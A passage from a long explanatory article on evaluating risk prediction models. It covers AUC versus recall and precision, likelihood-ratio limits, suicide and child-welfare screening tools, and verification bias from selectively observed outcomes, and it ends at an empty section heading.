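The reliability of recall, like that of AUC, depended on the number of events. Precision and accuracy depended on the event rate even in large samples.

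Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of AUC explains why Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues could reach a different conclusion. These are the approximate margins of error for an AUC of 0.83:

| Events | Non-events | Prevalence | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | ±0.058 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | ±0.050 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | ±0.016 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | ±0.008 |

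In a sample of 10,000, the margin of error for AUC is six times larger at a prevalence of 1% than at 50%, because there are 100 events instead of 5,000. But adding 9,800 non-events to a sample of 100 events and 100 non-events makes the estimate slightly more precise, even though prevalence falls from 50% to 1%. An agency that wants a reliable AUC for a rare event should therefore consider the number of events in its test data rather than the percentage.

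### Hand's objection about costs

Hand's deeper objection to AUC applies to common events as well as rare ones. It concerns the harm ratio, which is the harm of one missed event divided by the harm of one false alarm. For any harm ratio, an agency can find the threshold that minimizes total harm. If it is unsure of the ratio, it can average that minimum harm over plausible ratios. To compare two models fairly, it should give each ratio the same weight for both.

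Hand proved in 2009 that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with weights that depend on the model's own scores. In the example, flagging a tier is worthwhile if the cost ratio is higher than the number of non-events per event in that tier, which for the bottom tier is 198 in Model A and 594 in Model B. The average equivalent to AUC weights each tier's number by the share of people in that tier, and the bottom tier holds about 60% of the population in both models. AUC therefore puts most of its weight on a cost ratio of 198 for Model A and 594 for Model B.

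Hand argued that AUC in effect weighs missed events against false alarms differently for each model. This makes little sense, because the harm of missing an event doesn't depend on which model missed it. He proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every model.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). Hand's result assumes that the agency always chooses the best threshold for its costs. Flach and his coauthors dropped that assumption and set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen person. AUC then corresponds to the average loss when all costs are equally likely, and the costs are weighted the same way for every model.

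Their later work on threshold rules extends this to an agency that sets its flag rate according to its costs. The average loss is then

1/3 + prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − 2 × AUC)

With equal numbers of events and non-events, this formula gives the losses they reported for naive Bayes and the decision tree.

The reply shows mathematically that AUC can be a consistent average, but this is of little use to a screening programme. Under either rule, the agency would flag half the population on average. At a prevalence of 1%, even raising AUC from 0.5 to 1 would lower the loss only from 0.333 to 0.323, because nearly all of the loss comes from false alarms. AUC is easier to defend as a measure of ranking than as a summary of the harm a model's errors would cause.

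### AUC in public risk tools

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are mainly concerned with how governments use AUC. One of their cases is PATTERN, a tool the US Department of Justice uses to predict whether people leaving federal prison will be arrested again or return to custody. The scores affect whether prisoners can earn earlier release. PATTERN's developers called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUC was about 15% higher than the average for those tools. The department also called it racially neutral because its AUC was nearly equal across racial groups.

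Neither conclusion follows from the AUC. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates at the threshold in use. The department has changed PATTERN's thresholds several times, partly to reduce racial disparities, but moving a threshold does not change the AUC.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, answer that the fault lies in careless use, which can spoil any measure. They object especially to treating disagreement with accuracy as evidence against AUC, since accuracy has well-known faults of its own. They also point out that officials, like many medical authors, use "accuracy" loosely. (They go too far in claiming that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval. It is a proportion, and such formulas are standard.)

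The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that using AUC is "not inherently bad", and advise developers to choose measures that suit the task, which may include AUC. Baker and colleagues agree that no one should select a model on a single measure or set a universal pass mark such as 0.7. A result that Minus cites gives another reason to distrust pass marks. If people's true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated model could not have an AUC above 0.83.

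Baker and colleagues are right that replacing AUC with accuracy would make matters worse, particularly for rare events. But PATTERN also illustrates how an agency can defend a tool by its AUC without ever explaining who will be flagged or why. This risk is smaller with recall and accuracy because they can't be calculated without choosing a threshold.

### F1 and partial AUC

Two other measures are common alternatives to AUC. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

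F1 = 2 × true positives / (people flagged + events)

F1 is 0.40 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B at their shipped thresholds. Its formula doesn't include true negatives, so the large number of people without the event doesn't inflate it.

However, F1 has a problem similar to the one Hand found in AUC. Flagging one more person adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice that person's risk to the numerator. This raises F1 only if the risk is more than half the current F1. With Model A, flagging someone raises F1 if their risk is above 20%, which means accepting up to four false alarms for each event caught. With Model B, the cut-off is about 5%, or up to 18 false alarms. An agency that set its thresholds by F1 would value the same missed event differently depending on the model.

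Partial AUC measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with false positive rates below 10%. Baker and colleagues recommend it when only some thresholds are realistic. They argue that even if an agency has chosen one threshold, performance at nearby thresholds matters because the population may change. In the example, partial AUC for false positive rates below 10% would favour Model A.

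Van Calster and colleagues object that the limits of the range used for partial AUC have no basis in misclassification costs. Requiring at least 90% recall, for example, could lead to very different thresholds depending on the model and the prevalence. Partial AUC is also harder to interpret. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, has an AUC of 0.91 but a partial AUC of 0.14 when only recall above 80% counts. To make sense of the 0.14, a reader has to know that the highest possible value is 0.20.

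For a programme that knows roughly how many people it can flag, partial AUC is still more relevant than the full AUC. Recall at a few realistic flag rates would give much the same information and be easier to understand.

### Proper measures and what to report

Van Calster and colleagues judge 32 measures by two standards, one of which is whether a measure is "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives everyone their correct probability.

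A wrong model can often have higher accuracy than a correct one. Suppose an agency flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, and 1,000 people each have a true risk of 20%. A correct model flags all of them, and about 200 have the event, so its accuracy is about 20%. A model that wrongly gives them all a 5% risk flags none of them, and its accuracy is about 80%. It is even easier for a wrong model to get perfect recall, since a model that gives everyone a 99% risk catches every event.

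AUC is "semi-proper", meaning that a wrong model cannot have a higher expected AUC than the correct one but can tie with it by ranking people in the same order. The Brier score is strictly proper, so only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score.

The other standard is that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the paper, reports that 17 measures met both standards, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

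It recommends that every study of a medical prediction model report four things:

- AUC, to show how well the model ranks people
- a calibration plot, to show whether events are as frequent as the model predicts
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives according to their relative harm
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event, to show how much the two groups overlap

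The list does not include recall, accuracy or AUPRC. Model B has a higher AUC than Model A, but Model A could have the higher net benefit and be the better choice for an agency that wants to flag only people at high risk.

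## What does a recall figure mean when events are rare and costly to miss?

An agency that fears missing a child in danger might ask for a model that catches at least 90% of events. All three models in the example can do this, but Model B would have to flag 4,050 of the 10,000 people, Model C about 5,850 and Model A about 8,010. Flagging 9,000 people at random would also catch 90% of events, on average.

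Random flagging catches the same share of events as the share of people it flags, so a recall figure means little without the flag rate. Model B's recall of 60% is 5.7 times its flag rate of 10.5%. Model C's recall of 92% is only 1.5 times its flag rate of 60.3%. This ratio also shows how much more common events are among flagged people than in the whole population:

recall / flag rate = precision / prevalence

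*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* gives recall at several flag rates. These are the results for suicide within 30 days of leaving hospital:

| Flag rate | Recall | Precision | Recall / flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36.7% | 0.39% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 56.5% | 0.30% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 83.1% | 0.22% | 4.2 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row. Recall more than doubles because the model flags four times as many people. At the highest flag rate, the model raises about 450 false alarms for each suicide it correctly predicts.

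### From recall to precision

True positives make up a share of the population equal to recall × prevalence, and false positives a share equal to the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is therefore

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

For Model B this is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.099) = 5.7%. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives a simpler version, in odds:

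precision / (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

Model B's likelihood ratio is 6 and the odds of an event are 1 to 99, so it produces 6 true positives for every 99 false positives.

At a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate, called the likelihood ratio. If Model B caught all 100 events with the same number of false alarms, its likelihood ratio would rise to 10 and its precision to 9.2%. Halving the false alarms without catching any more events would raise them slightly more, to 12 and 10.8%.

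For half of its flags to be right, Model B would need a likelihood ratio of 99. At 60% recall, it would have to raise only 60 false alarms instead of 990. Model A has a higher ratio, about 149, but it achieves this by flagging only 50 people, and it misses 70 of the 100 events.

### The likelihood ratio wall

Marco Pollanen, in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses the same formula to calculate the lowest likelihood ratio that can give a chosen precision:

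| Precision wanted | 10% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 3% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

The bound follows from Bayes' theorem alone, so it applies to any classifier, including a person's unaided judgement.

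Pollanen examines the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. Typically, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony, so a tool would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 for half its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6.

The most direct evidence for that estimate comes from one tool, COMPAS, and 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. Its high-risk flag had a recall of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Precision was 47%, but 17.3% of the people in these data reoffended violently, under a broader definition of violent reoffending. At a prevalence of 3%, the same flag would have a precision of about 12%. For other tools, Pollanen infers likelihood ratios from AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. This is less direct evidence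 because the ratio also depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold could raise the ratio, as with Model A, but the tool would then miss most of the people who go on to offend.

Recalibration does not get around the bound. It replaces each score with a better estimate of the probability but normally keeps people in the same order. If a score of 0.30 becomes 0.04, the people at or above 0.30 before are the same people at or above 0.04 afterwards. Recall, the false positive rate and their ratio are therefore unchanged. Keeping the threshold at 0.30 would flag a different number of people, but the model could already have reached that point on its ROC curve by moving the threshold. (Pollanen also argues that heavier policing can lower the precision a tool can reach for some groups.)

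### When low precision is a reason not to use a model

Pollanen takes the 50% benchmark from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", but only as an analogy. US federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous before a court can detain them on that ground. In one survey, federal judges put that standard at about 75% on average.

The argument against acting on flags is strong here. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a prevalence of 3%, precision is 11%. Even if detention always worked, a court that detained everyone flagged would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence, and eight of them would not have committed one.

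The claim is much weaker when a flag leads to a phone call or a short appointment. Pollanen accepts this and limits the claim to decisions, such as detention, that require high confidence about an individual.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how precise a model's flags must be for a prevention programme to be cost-effective. They set the limit at $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained. In their simulation, every flagged patient had a $76 evaluation and was then offered either follow-up calls, which cost $96 and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, or cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%.

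The calls needed a precision of only 0.8% for suicide attempts, and the therapy needed 1.7%. At 0.8%, about 124 of every 125 flags are false alarms. Preventing one attempt would require flagging about 735 people and spending roughly $126,000 on evaluations and calls.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. The effects came from trials of people already known to be at risk, and Ross and colleagues assumed that the same percentage reduction would apply to people flagged by a model. A health system willing to pay only $50,000 for a year of healthy life would need higher precision, but still far below 50%, because a false alarm costs so little compared with a suicide attempt.

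### Two-stage screening

A cheap second assessment can also raise precision before any more serious step. Suppose staff recheck the 1,050 people Model B flags, using an assessment with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate within that group. They would correctly confirm 54 of the 60 events and wrongly confirm 99 of the 990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 5.7% to 35%, while recall would fall from 60% to 54%.

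The likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply, here 6 × 9 = 54, provided the second stage performs as well on flagged people as it would on everyone else. Their recalls also multiply. The second stage cannot find any of the 40 events the first missed, so the first stage needs high recall. The second can then remove many of the false alarms.

In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of a short questionnaire, which staff had used to screen patients, and a model based on health records. They used data from 26,896 emergency department visits by mainly American Indian patients. A suicide attempt or death followed within 90 days of 102 visits (0.4%).

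| Who counts as at risk | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive questionnaire | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Top 5% of model scores | 42.9% | 3.5% |
| Top 25% of model scores | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Top 5% and positive questionnaire | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Top 5% or positive questionnaire | 47.8% | 2.7% |
| Top 25% or positive questionnaire | 79.5% | 1.2% |

Requiring both signs of risk gave the highest precision but missed seven events in eight. The questionnaire's likelihood ratio was about 6 and the model's about 9.5. If the two had been independent, these ratios could have been multiplied and the combined precision would have been about 18%, but it was 5%. The questionnaire and the model often raised false alarms about the same patients, perhaps partly because the model used earlier questionnaire results.

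The questionnaire was a poor second stage because it missed most events. Goklish and colleagues prefer to follow up when either the questionnaire or the model flags a patient, so that the model can catch patients the questionnaire misses. This lowers precision to raise recall, which is reasonable if the next step is only a conversation with a clinician.

### How many events does a recall figure need?

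Recall is a proportion of events, which is why its reliability in Minus's simulations depended on the number of events. Suppose a test includes 20 events and the model catches 17. Recall is 85%, but the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 69% to 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of events and z is 1.96. For a model that catches 17 of 20 events, the interval is 64% to 95%, so the model might miss anywhere from one event in 20 to more than one in three.

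| Events caught | Recall | 95% Wilson interval | People screened at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% | 2,000 |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% | 10,000 |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% | 20,000 |
| 850 of 1,000 | 85% | 83% to 87% | 100,000 |

Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 200 events when recall is near 85%, and about 370 when it is near 60%. Model B's recall of 60%, measured on 100 events, has an interval of 50% to 69%. Its false positive rate of 10% is much more certain, at plus or minus 0.6 points, because it is measured on 9,900 people without the event.

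Repeated visits by the same person add less information than visits by different people. The 102 events in the emergency department study came from 55 patients, because one attempt could follow several visits. The model's recall was 42.9%, with an interval from 29% to 57%, about as wide as 55 separate events would give.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and 29 tests of models on new data, and judged that 77% of these had too few events. Their minimum was ten events per candidate predictor for building a model and 100 events for testing one. The shortfall was mostly in building models, since 83% of the tests on new data had enough events. But even with 100 events, a recall near 60% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

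### How accurate are suicide prediction models?

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 events, which were suicides or self-harm that led to hospital treatment. Most were cohort studies, which follow a group of people to see who has the event. The others were case-control studies, which select people with and without the event, often in equal numbers.

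| Event and type of study | AUC | Recall | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Prevalence | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 1.6% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 2.1% | 16% |

For self-harm, recall was 82% in the case-control studies and 46% in the cohort studies, but precision was almost equal when Spittal and colleagues applied the same prevalence to both. The case-control studies also had a higher false positive rate, so the likelihood ratio was similar in both groups.

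They also calculated precision for groups with different risks over one year. With a likelihood ratio of 10, at the top of the range they found, the results were:

| Event and group | Prevalence | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
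| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They point out that the models class more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk, and that most people classed as high risk do neither. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering each of them effective aftercare.

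The finding about missed events depends partly on the threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of people. The threshold also matters in a dispute over OxSATS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. Two critics wrote that it would miss more than half of suicides. Fazel, Runeson and colleagues (2026), who developed the tool, replied in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools* that recall was 82% at its main threshold. They did not report what share of people that threshold flagged, so the 82% is hard to judge.

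Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue for targeted use, since low precision may not matter if a flag does no harm and the help it brings has other benefits. The same model could be worth using to offer a safety plan but not to admit someone to hospital. In the newest study, *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) tested one model for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and another for bipolar disorder on Finnish patients, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.77 respectively. They propose using the models only alongside clinical judgement, to target low-intensity help such as more frequent follow-up.

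Clinicians' own judgment may also be worse than a model's. Fazel and colleagues cite a study, the only one of its kind they knew of, in which clinicians' assessments of patients after self-harm had an AUC of only 0.54.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues go further and say that blanket criticism of the models' performance is not evidence-based. Their main evidence is a median AUC of 0.81 in tests on new data. This doesn't answer the objection about precision, and only 8% of the models they reviewed had been tested this way.

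The disagreement is largely about what happens to people who are not flagged. If a hospital can assess everyone who comes in after self-harm, a model adds little and may give false reassurance about those it misses. In primary care, where doctors cannot assess every patient for suicide risk, a flag could bring help to people who would otherwise get none. Ross and colleagues found that, at 95% specificity, follow-up calls would be cost-effective with a recall of 17%, and therapy with a recall of 36%. The self-harm models had a pooled recall of 46%, but many were tested on psychiatric patients and might do worse in primary care.

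Spittal and colleagues object that many of the people such a programme missed could also have benefited. This is a good reason not to withdraw help from people with low scores, but a weaker reason not to offer extra help to people with high scores.

### Severity and timing

Recall counts every event equally, so a death counts the same as an injury that heals in a week. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, about 9% of suicide attempts were fatal. If nine of the example's 100 events were deaths, Model B's recall of 60% could mean it caught all nine or none of them. Reporting recall separately for deaths would help, but the estimate would be very uncertain. Catching five of nine, for example, would give an interval of 27% to 81%.

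In the emergency department study, 14 of the 55 patients who attempted suicide or died had a positive questionnaire in the 90 days before. None of the patients who died had one. With so few patients, this could be chance, but the combined recall figure doesn't show that the questionnaire missed everyone who died.

Recall also doesn't measure how much time a flag leaves to act. An event the day after the flag counts the same as one 11 months later. Staff usually need to know who is at risk in the next few days or weeks, and events are much rarer over short periods. In an example from Spittal and colleagues, the prevalence of self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital is 6.5% over a year but 2.1% over four weeks. For a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, precision would fall from 58% to 30%.

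Recall can stay much the same while precision falls as events get rarer. When the veterans' model flagged 5% of patients, its recall was 41% for suicides within seven days and 45% for suicides within 180 days. Its precision was 0.19% for the seven-day period and 1.6% for the 180-day period.

A flag can also last so long that it gives staff little idea of when to act. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model for people in New South Wales who receive medication for opioid dependence. It predicts self-harm over the next 30 days with a recall of 69%, and flags about 5,160 of 28,000 people each month. Only about 450 of those flagged had no flag the month before.

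Some published recall figures could not be achieved in practice. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found studies that chose the moment of prediction by counting back from the suicide attempt, and others that used records up to the event. Clinicians do not know when an attempt will happen, so they could not use these models on current patients.

### Does acting on a flag help?

Catching an event prevents it only if the response works. Suppose everyone flagged by Model B gets the follow-up calls, and the calls reduce events by 17%. They would prevent about 10 of the 60 events the model catches. Model A catches only 30, but it flags so few people that the agency might be able to offer them all therapy. If therapy reduced events by 53%, Model A would prevent about 16 events, more than Model B, despite having half the recall.

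The US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme offers outreach and coordinated care to the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) compared these patients with those just below the cut-off, before and after the programme began, and found no link between the programme and suicide deaths. Over 24 months the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.24, so the result is compatible with a fall of about a third or a rise of about a quarter. They estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, and they had about 266,000 observations. An earlier evaluation had found fewer non-fatal attempts among patients in the programme, so its effect may also depend on the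 severity of the event.

Randomised trials could give a clearer answer, but in March 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of none that had measured the effect of using a suicide prediction model. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* has since reported a trial with 561 patients, in which a model's flag prompted clinicians to assess the patient in person. A pop-up alert led to more assessments than a less intrusive one, but the trial was too small to test whether this reduced suicidal behaviour. A larger trial, described in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, will test whether using a model in the behavioural health clinics of three large health systems reduces suicide attempts.

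## Can recall be measured when outcomes are seen for only some people?

Calculating recall requires a count of all the events, including those nobody found, and often no such count exists. A child welfare agency learns what happened in a home mainly when it investigates, and a hospital can confirm a blocked artery only in patients sent for an invasive test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded.

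Suppose an agency receives 2,000 reports about children and investigates half of them. Its screening tool flags 500.

| | Flagged reports | Events among them | Other reports | Events among them | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated | 400 | 60 | 600 | 20 | 75% |
| Never investigated | 100 | 10 | 900 | 30 | 25% |
| All | 500 | 70 | 1,500 | 50 | 58% |

The agency knows the outcomes in the first row only, so it would report a recall of 75%. The tool actually flags 70 of the 120 events, a recall of 58%. The reported figure is too high because staff mostly close reports that look harmless, and the tool is also likely to miss events in those reports.

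Published figures for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool have this limitation. Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records, one for each child on each referral, but built and tested their models on the 45,801 that staff had screened in for investigation. The chosen model's recall of 54% therefore applies only to investigated referrals, although staff use the tool to decide which referrals to investigate.

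The tool's developers acknowledge the problem in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). About 53% of screened-out children were reported again within two years. In a preliminary analysis, the models still performed well on children whom staff first screened out and soon afterwards screened in. This analysis leaves out the children who were not reported again.

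### Verification bias and how to correct for it

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, because doctors verify a disease mostly in patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Another 40 have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, recall is 50/55, or 91%.

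The statisticians Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the event rate among verified people to everyone with the same test result:

corrected recall = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

F and U are the numbers of people flagged and not flagged, and f and u are the event rates among the people doctors verified in each group. In the example, F × f is 100 × 50/75, or about 67 cancers, and U × u is 400 × 5/40, or 50 cancers. The correction lowers recall to 67/117, or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

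For the agency above, the same formula gives 500 × 15% = 75 events among flagged reports and 1,500 × 3.3% = 50 among the others. The corrected recall is therefore 60%, close to the true 58%. It is slightly too high because staff were good at recognising harmless reports among the flagged ones. Only 10% of the flagged reports they closed involved an event, compared with 15% of those they investigated.

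The correction assumes that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that people with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not doctors verify their outcome. A doctor who orders a biopsy after feeling a lump breaks this assumption, unless the analysis also accounts for the lump.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate of recall. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, use data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom went on to have the definitive test. Recall was 97.5% among those 471. The Begg and Greenes correction lowered it to 81.9%, and a method that allows the disease itself to affect who gets the definitive test gave 71.2%. The data alone can't show which corrected figure is right.

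The correction is also unstable when doctors find few missed cases, as is common in screening. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, Cronin and Vickers's corrected recall would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10% and the true AUC was 0.75. In 95% of runs, the corrected AUC fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as wide a range as a fully verified study of 100 people would give.

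### When doctors know more than the model

Selective labels can reverse a model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms from emergency patients who had an invasive heart test. The models predicted whether doctors would then treat a narrowed artery with a stent or bypass surgery. Their AUCs among tested patients were 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for a major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

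A patient with a normal ECG usually has the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. A model trained only on these patients' ECGs learns this association, which does not hold for untested patients.

The change of outcome could explain some of the drop, since many cardiac events have causes other than a missed blockage. But a model trained to detect complete blockages, which are more visible on an ECG, predicted the same outcome in the same untested patients with an AUC of 0.71, so ECGs contain some information about that outcome.

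Schubert and colleagues also tried to correct the reversal in a simulation. Giving more weight to the kinds of ECG that doctors rarely follow up did not help. Weighting by each patient's true chance of being tested did help, but it used information the model did not have.

### Removal from home as a proxy for harm

Even a complete record can measure the wrong outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts placements, which are court-ordered removals from home. The developers use these decisions by public authorities as a proxy for severe maltreatment.

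Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for using removal as a proxy for harm. The county can observe removals directly, and the staff who screen calls do not decide on removals, so they cannot easily make the tool's predictions come true. But Chouldechova and colleagues warn that racial differences in reporting and investigation could make removal a better proxy in some groups than in others. Vaithianathan and colleagues also accept that the model may predict how the system responds to a family more than the danger to the child.

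A further problem, raised in the American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*, is that the tool influences which families the county investigates, and so which children it removes, and the county then uses those removals to judge the tool. This feedback could affect any test on data from after the tool came into use in August 2016. It cannot have affected the 54% recall figure, because that figure is based on referrals from 2010 to 2014, which the developers followed up until July 2016.

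### Checks against hospital records and deaths

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the tool's scores with records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. Because these records include children whom staff screened out, they largely avoid the selective labels problem, although a doctor still has to recognise an injury as abuse. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a later hospital visit after a high-risk referral divided by the odds after any other referral, so a ratio of 1 means no link.

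| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer serves as a placebo outcome because abuse does not cause it. A link between scores and cancer would suggest that the scores partly reflect something other than abuse, such as how often a family uses the hospital.

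The results show that high scores are associated with injuries as well as with removals. They do not support the county's conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". High scores are more strongly associated with injuries of any kind than with abusive injuries. For all children together, the interval for cancer, the placebo outcome, runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes both 1 and the ratio for abusive injury. For children who are not Black, the placebo test failed: the ratio for cancer (1.68, interval 1.16 to 2.43) was slightly above the ratio for abusive injury.

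An odds ratio of 1.46 also implies a modest recall. The county's high-risk group contains about 24% of referrals. If abusive injuries are rare, the share of them that followed a high-risk referral is roughly

1.46 × 0.24 / (1.46 × 0.24 + 0.76) = 32%

Flagging referrals at random would catch 24%. The tool's recall for removals, at almost the same flag rate, was 54%.

Several of the developers published another hospital comparison in 2020. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, high-risk children had 2.0 abuse-related injuries per 1,000 and low-risk children had 0.2, and scores had no link with cancer. Such injuries were very rare even in the high-risk group. The tenfold gap is probably larger than in the earlier comparison, partly because the reference group is low-risk children rather than everyone else.

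There is less evidence on deaths. Vaithianathan and colleagues mention a check against "critical events", which include deaths and near-deaths, but their validation results cover only hospital visits. Chouldechova and colleagues write that the county's reviews of critical incidents found many cases where staff had repeatedly screened out calls about the child. Some of the worst events therefore followed screened-out reports, which the models were not trained on.

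A New Zealand model comes closer to supplying the missing figure. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes how researchers built the model to predict officially confirmed maltreatment, using data on children born in 2010, and then scored children born in 2011. The American Academy of Pediatrics reports that half of the children who later died from injuries had scores in the top 10% at birth. That is a recall of 50% at a flag rate of 10%, five times the recall of random flagging. Officials record deaths whether or not anyone has investigated the family. But these deaths include accidents, and child deaths are rare enough that the 50% is probably quite uncertain.

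### When a flag prevents the event

Successful prevention makes a classifier look worse, because children who were correctly flagged and then protected count as false alarms. Suppose the agency in the example acts on its 500 flags and prevents 20 of the 70 events among them. Its records will then contain 50 events among flagged reports and 50 among the others. Measured recall falls from 58% to 50% and precision from 14% to 10%, even if every remaining event is recorded.

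A proxy outcome can also inflate recall. If investigators look harder for problems in families with high scores, they may remove more children from those families, and recall for removals would rise even though the tool had not improved. To reduce this risk, Allegheny County does not show the scores to the staff who investigate.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that affect both what happens and which outcomes people see. In one of its examples, a model that learns only from the people it accepts gets data on just one kind of person and one outcome, so the new data can't show how well it would perform on anyone else. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a similar problem in intensive care, when predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. Treatment decisions there determine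 which patients' recovery doctors can observe, so the paper adds experts' judgements of what would otherwise have happened.

Testing a model on data from before its introduction ensures that its own flags didn't affect the outcomes, though any help families were already getting could have. An agency could also withhold scores from staff in a random share of cases and measure recall in those cases.

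### Siblings in the training and test data

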